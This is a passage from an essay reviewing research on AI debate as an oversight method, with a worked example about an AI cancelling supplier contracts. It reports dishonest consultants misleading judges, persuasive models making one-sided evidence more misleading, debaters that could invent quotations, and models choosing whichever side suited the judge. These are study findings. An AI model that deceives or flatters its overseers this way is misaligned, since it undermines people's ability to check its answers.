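In 52 per cent of the cases where judges got the answer wrong after hearing a human consultant, the consultant was dishonest and the judge never managed to extract the key evidence. An opponent with access to the same story could have quoted it. But human consultants quoted more per round than human debaters did. Michael and colleagues suspect that judges needed less quotation in debates because a claim became more believable when a well-informed opponent failed to refute it.

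GPT-4 provided no such benefit as an opponent in 2023. It quoted less than half as much of the story per round as the human debaters, and about a third of what it quoted in debates was repetition. Khan and colleagues got better results partly by generating 16 drafts of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most persuasive. Judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. A more persuasive AI could therefore make one-sided evidence more misleading.

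Khan and colleagues limit their conclusion to debates in which the judge can verify quotations. Without that check, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which it was right. Even with real quotations, debate had less of an advantage when the judge could also read the passage. A 2024 study by Zachary Kenton and colleagues also found smaller gains on mathematics, coding and logic problems, where the judge had the same information as the debaters. These results suggest that an opponent would help less if it had only the same records as the acting AI.

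### People who already have an opinion

The judges of the short stories began with no view of the answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied 68 people who already had views on the subject, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Each person judged whether a claim was true, for example that home-made cloth masks block viral particles less well than surgical masks. They then spent three rounds with either one copy of GPT-4o or two copies arguing opposite sides, and judged the claim again. Every copy had reference sources.

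| What people heard | Sessions | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Consultancy | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Consultancy, with the consultant arguing for the truth | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| Consultancy, with the consultant arguing for a falsehood | 230 | 61% | 37% |

(The last two rows combine results that Rahman and colleagues report separately.)

Consultancy changed people's accuracy little overall because they followed good and bad advisers alike, and the two large effects nearly cancelled out. Debate protected people from the bad adviser, but it left them less accurate than the good adviser did because they also heard a competent case for the wrong answer.

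An opponent is therefore more useful when the consultant is less reliable. At these rates, hearing the consultant alone would beat debate if the consultant were right more than about 70 per cent of the time (0.7 × 84 + 0.3 × 37 is roughly 70). This figure is rough, because people might respond differently to an adviser with a better record. It also treats all mistakes as equally serious, although wrongly ending a supplier's contract is much worse than wrongly keeping it for another month. Still, it is a reason to use an opponent for the doubtful suppliers and not for every line of the ledger.

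Debate also made people's confidence a better guide to their accuracy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and someone who always claimed to be 50 per cent sure would score 0.25. People scored 0.231 after debate. After consultancy, where they heard only one adviser, they scored 0.335, which is worse than if they had always claimed to be 50 per cent sure.

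Mainstream believers were 15 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For sceptics, the difference was only about 5 points, which could be due to chance.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tried newer debaters and less familiar subjects. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about scientific and technological developments such as supersonic aircraft. Both knew far more about the topics than the human judges, though neither had a document that the judges lacked. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after debate. After consultancy it went from 51.25 to 48.75 per cent, even though consultancy made the judges more confident.

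The rise after debate is statistically reliable, but the evidence that debate works better than consultancy is weaker than it looks. The debate group happened to start ten points lower than the consultancy group and finished only nine points higher. The percentages imply groups of about 92 and 80 people, too few to rule out chance for a gap of that size. Together with Rahman and colleagues' larger experiment, though, the result is fair evidence that people judge better when a second model argues the other side.

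### When the judge is another model

In the supplier case, the judge may well be the acting AI. Carro and colleagues showed the same kind of debates to models, and the effect on accuracy varied. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, although the drop could be due to chance, and the accuracy of three other commercial models barely changed. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent, slightly worse than flipping a coin.

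Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information, and is less useful for revising a belief the judge already has. The model judges' training data probably included most of the relevant facts. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a mistaken general view of the topic, it answered 13 per cent of the specific questions correctly before the debate and 8 per cent after. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the same kind of instruction, improved from 4 to 20 per cent.

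An AI that has settled on Reading A is in a somewhat similar position, and a debate could make it more committed to that reading. But the models in the experiment may have been following the instruction to hold a view rather than defending a conclusion of their own.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a better account of when a model judge benefits. In it, a strong model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a second copy of that model acts as critic and may agree or disagree. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. The judge can see the whole problem and the proposed solution, so the critic has no hidden text to reveal.

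They scored the judges by macro-F1, which is harder to inflate than accuracy. For the label "correct", precision is the share of solutions labelled correct that are correct, and recall is the share of correct solutions that are labelled correct. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for "correct" and the F1 for "incorrect". If 70 solutions out of 100 are correct and a judge approves them all, its accuracy is 70 per cent. Its F1 is 0.82 for "correct" but 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is 0.41.

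The next table compares debate with consultancy. Its last two columns show how often the judge had checked the solution for itself when it reached a correct verdict.

| Debater and judge | Change in macro-F1, in points | Checked, without a critic | Checked, with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 (logic) | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash (logic) | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
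| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B (code) | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B (code) | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (code) | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

(With a simpler prompt, the gain for the third pair was 7.3 points.)

The critic helped in the first three pairs, where it was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge treated its objection as a claim to check. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised what the critic had said instead of checking it. Both conditions failed together, so the experiment can't show which matters more. Because there were only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues present the pattern only as a well-supported hypothesis.

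One critique produced nearly all of the benefit. In the pairs that improved, 94 to 99 per cent of verdicts were the same whether judges read only the opening statements or the whole debate. This agrees with Arnesen and colleagues' finding about rebuttal. In code problems, a second consultant did not make up for the lack of a critic, so extra advocacy and computing power alone don't explain the gain.

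### The supplier case with an opponent

Suppose 40 suppliers on the AI's list have had no order in 90 days, and the operations team plans to reorder from four of them. As in the earlier example, a mistake costs 10 and a question costs 2. An AI that follows Reading A cancels all 40 contracts, makes four mistakes, and loses 40.

An opponent that sees only the instruction and a ledger covering the past few months can argue that "no longer use" suggests the firm has finished with a supplier for good, that the manager never mentioned 90 days, and that firms buy some things only once a year. These are good arguments, but they apply equally to all 40 suppliers. Each supplier still has a 10 per cent chance of being one that operations needs, so cancelling any one contract has an expected cost of 1, less than the cost of asking about it. An AI that weighed the suppliers one at a time would still cancel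 every contract.

The arguments are useful if they prompt a single question about the whole list, such as "Could any of these be seasonal, and who would know?" Asking it costs 2 and could save 40. Like the surveillance court's outside adviser, the second model supplies the rival reading, but someone else still has to supply the facts.

An opponent that can also read the operations plan would name the four suppliers and quote the planned orders. The acting AI could then check the four entries, keep those contracts and cancel the other 36. The check is essential because a model can easily invent a planned order. It serves the same purpose as Khan and colleagues' verified quotations.

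A firm that can show the plan to the acting AI should do so, but this may not remove the need for an opponent. The AI may still overlook what is in the plan, as the coding agents in TiGanEval often did with their own records.

| | The models see only the ledger | The models also see the operations plan |
|---|---|---|
| No opponent | The AI may never think of Reading B | The AI could find the planned orders, but may not look for them |
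| With an opponent | The AI hears the case for Reading B, but has to ask which suppliers it protects | The AI hears which four suppliers operations needs, and can check |

If operations does not want the purchasing department's AI to read its plans, it could run the opposing model itself and disclose only the relevant entries. That model would be close to a real opponent, because it would speak for people with their own interest in the result.

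The AI can learn something from an opponent's silence only if the opponent could see the relevant records. A vague objection could backfire with a human reader, as weak cases often did in McKenzie and colleagues' experiments. The log of a debate should therefore show which records each model could open.

The firm also has to decide who judges. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, the judge was weaker than the critic. If a model proposes Reading A and then rules on an objection from a copy of itself, the critic may have no advantage over the judge. A critic from another developer might have one, but models tend to misread the same unusual contracts, so it could share the mistake.

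The manager is probably a better judge than either model. Debate has helped human judges more reliably than model judges, and she knows things about her own purpose that neither model does. One critique gives most of the benefit, so she would need to read only a few sentences for each side, and only about the suppliers where the readings differ.

### Does the opponent have to mean it?

Elasky and colleagues' critic could agree with the proposed solution, whereas a simulated opponent has to object. When a critic is free to agree, its decision to object is itself evidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that such a critic objects to 80 per cent of wrong cancellations and 10 per cent of right ones. Among the 40 suppliers, it would raise about seven objections, and nearly half would be justified. An opponent required to object would raise 40 objections, of which only four would be justified.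 The acting AI would learn nothing from the fact that this opponent had objected, so it would have to judge each argument on its merits.

An assigned opponent might also argue less well when it disagrees with the side it is given. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested this with moral dilemmas and questions of opinion. They first asked four models for their own answers, repeatedly and in different words, and kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently. The models then debated both sides, with a fifth model as judge. The debaters were more persuasive when they defended their original answers.

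But when another model compared pairs of arguments by the same debater, it rated the arguments against the debater's own answer higher in quality, particularly in clarity and relevance. A model assigned to argue for Reading B might therefore write a good case and still lose. The experiment shows how assigning a side affects persuasion, but because the questions had no right answers, it can't show whether doing so leads a judge to the truth.

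People assigned to argue a position can quickly come to believe it, as many of Spamann's law students seem to have done. A colleague whom the firm told to defend Reading B might soon believe in it too. The colleague would then be a more committed advocate, but their belief would not be better evidence for Reading B.

Letting a model choose its side also has a drawback. In a 2025 experiment, Carro and colleagues described the judge's outlook to models and let them choose which position to argue. The models tended to choose the position that suited the judge over the one they had given as their own. A critic that knew the manager wanted to cut costs could likewise favor Reading A because it suited the manager. The firm could avoid this by asking the second model for its own reading before showing it the first model's answer or the manager's reasons, and then having it write the best case for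 the other reading regardless of its own view. The firm would get a somewhat informative opinion and an argument it could not otherwise count on.

### Known answers and a person's intent

Apart from the questions of opinion, the tasks in these experiments had answers that the researchers knew in advance, such as whether a program passes its tests. The judge has no such test for whether Reading B of the manager's "no longer use" is correct. Elasky and colleagues don't claim that their results extend to tasks without a clear check.

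The short-story experiments resemble the manager's case more than they first appear to. Some of the questions were ambiguous, and the debaters rated the official answer completely arguable about a tenth of the time. Michael and colleagues had told judges to choose the answer that the question's writer had marked correct, so in those cases the two sides were arguing about what the writer had in mind. The results don't show how well judges did on those questions.

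Michael and colleagues point out that a debate about a real user's question would be different, because the debaters would have to resolve the ambiguity from the user's own situation, reasons and goals. They would need a way to learn these, and might have to question the user before committing to an answer. In the supplier case, both models should be able to ask the manager why she wants the cuts before either argues about what she meant.

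They also warn that debaters could talk a user into a framing of the question that leads to an answer against the user's interests. This is a particular risk if the manager is the judge because, unlike the facts of a story, her intention may not be settled before the debate. She may never have thought about seasonal suppliers, and a persuasive case for a 90-day rule could leave her believing that she had wanted one all along. Hearing two opposing cases reduces the danger, since she sees both readings before she decides. Asking her an open question about her purpose before showing her the arguments would be safer still.

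Arbel and Hoffman's contracts with a hidden term would be a good test of whether an opposing model helps identify intent, because the parties wrote down what they meant. One model could predict the missing term, a second could argue for a different one, and researchers could compare the final choice with the real clause. The five contracts that all six models misread would be the most informative. If an opponent working from the same text led to the right term in some of those, a second argument would have corrected an error that the models share. If it corrected none, and also turned correct predictions into wrong ones in other contracts, a firm would do better to work on getting access to the operations plan.
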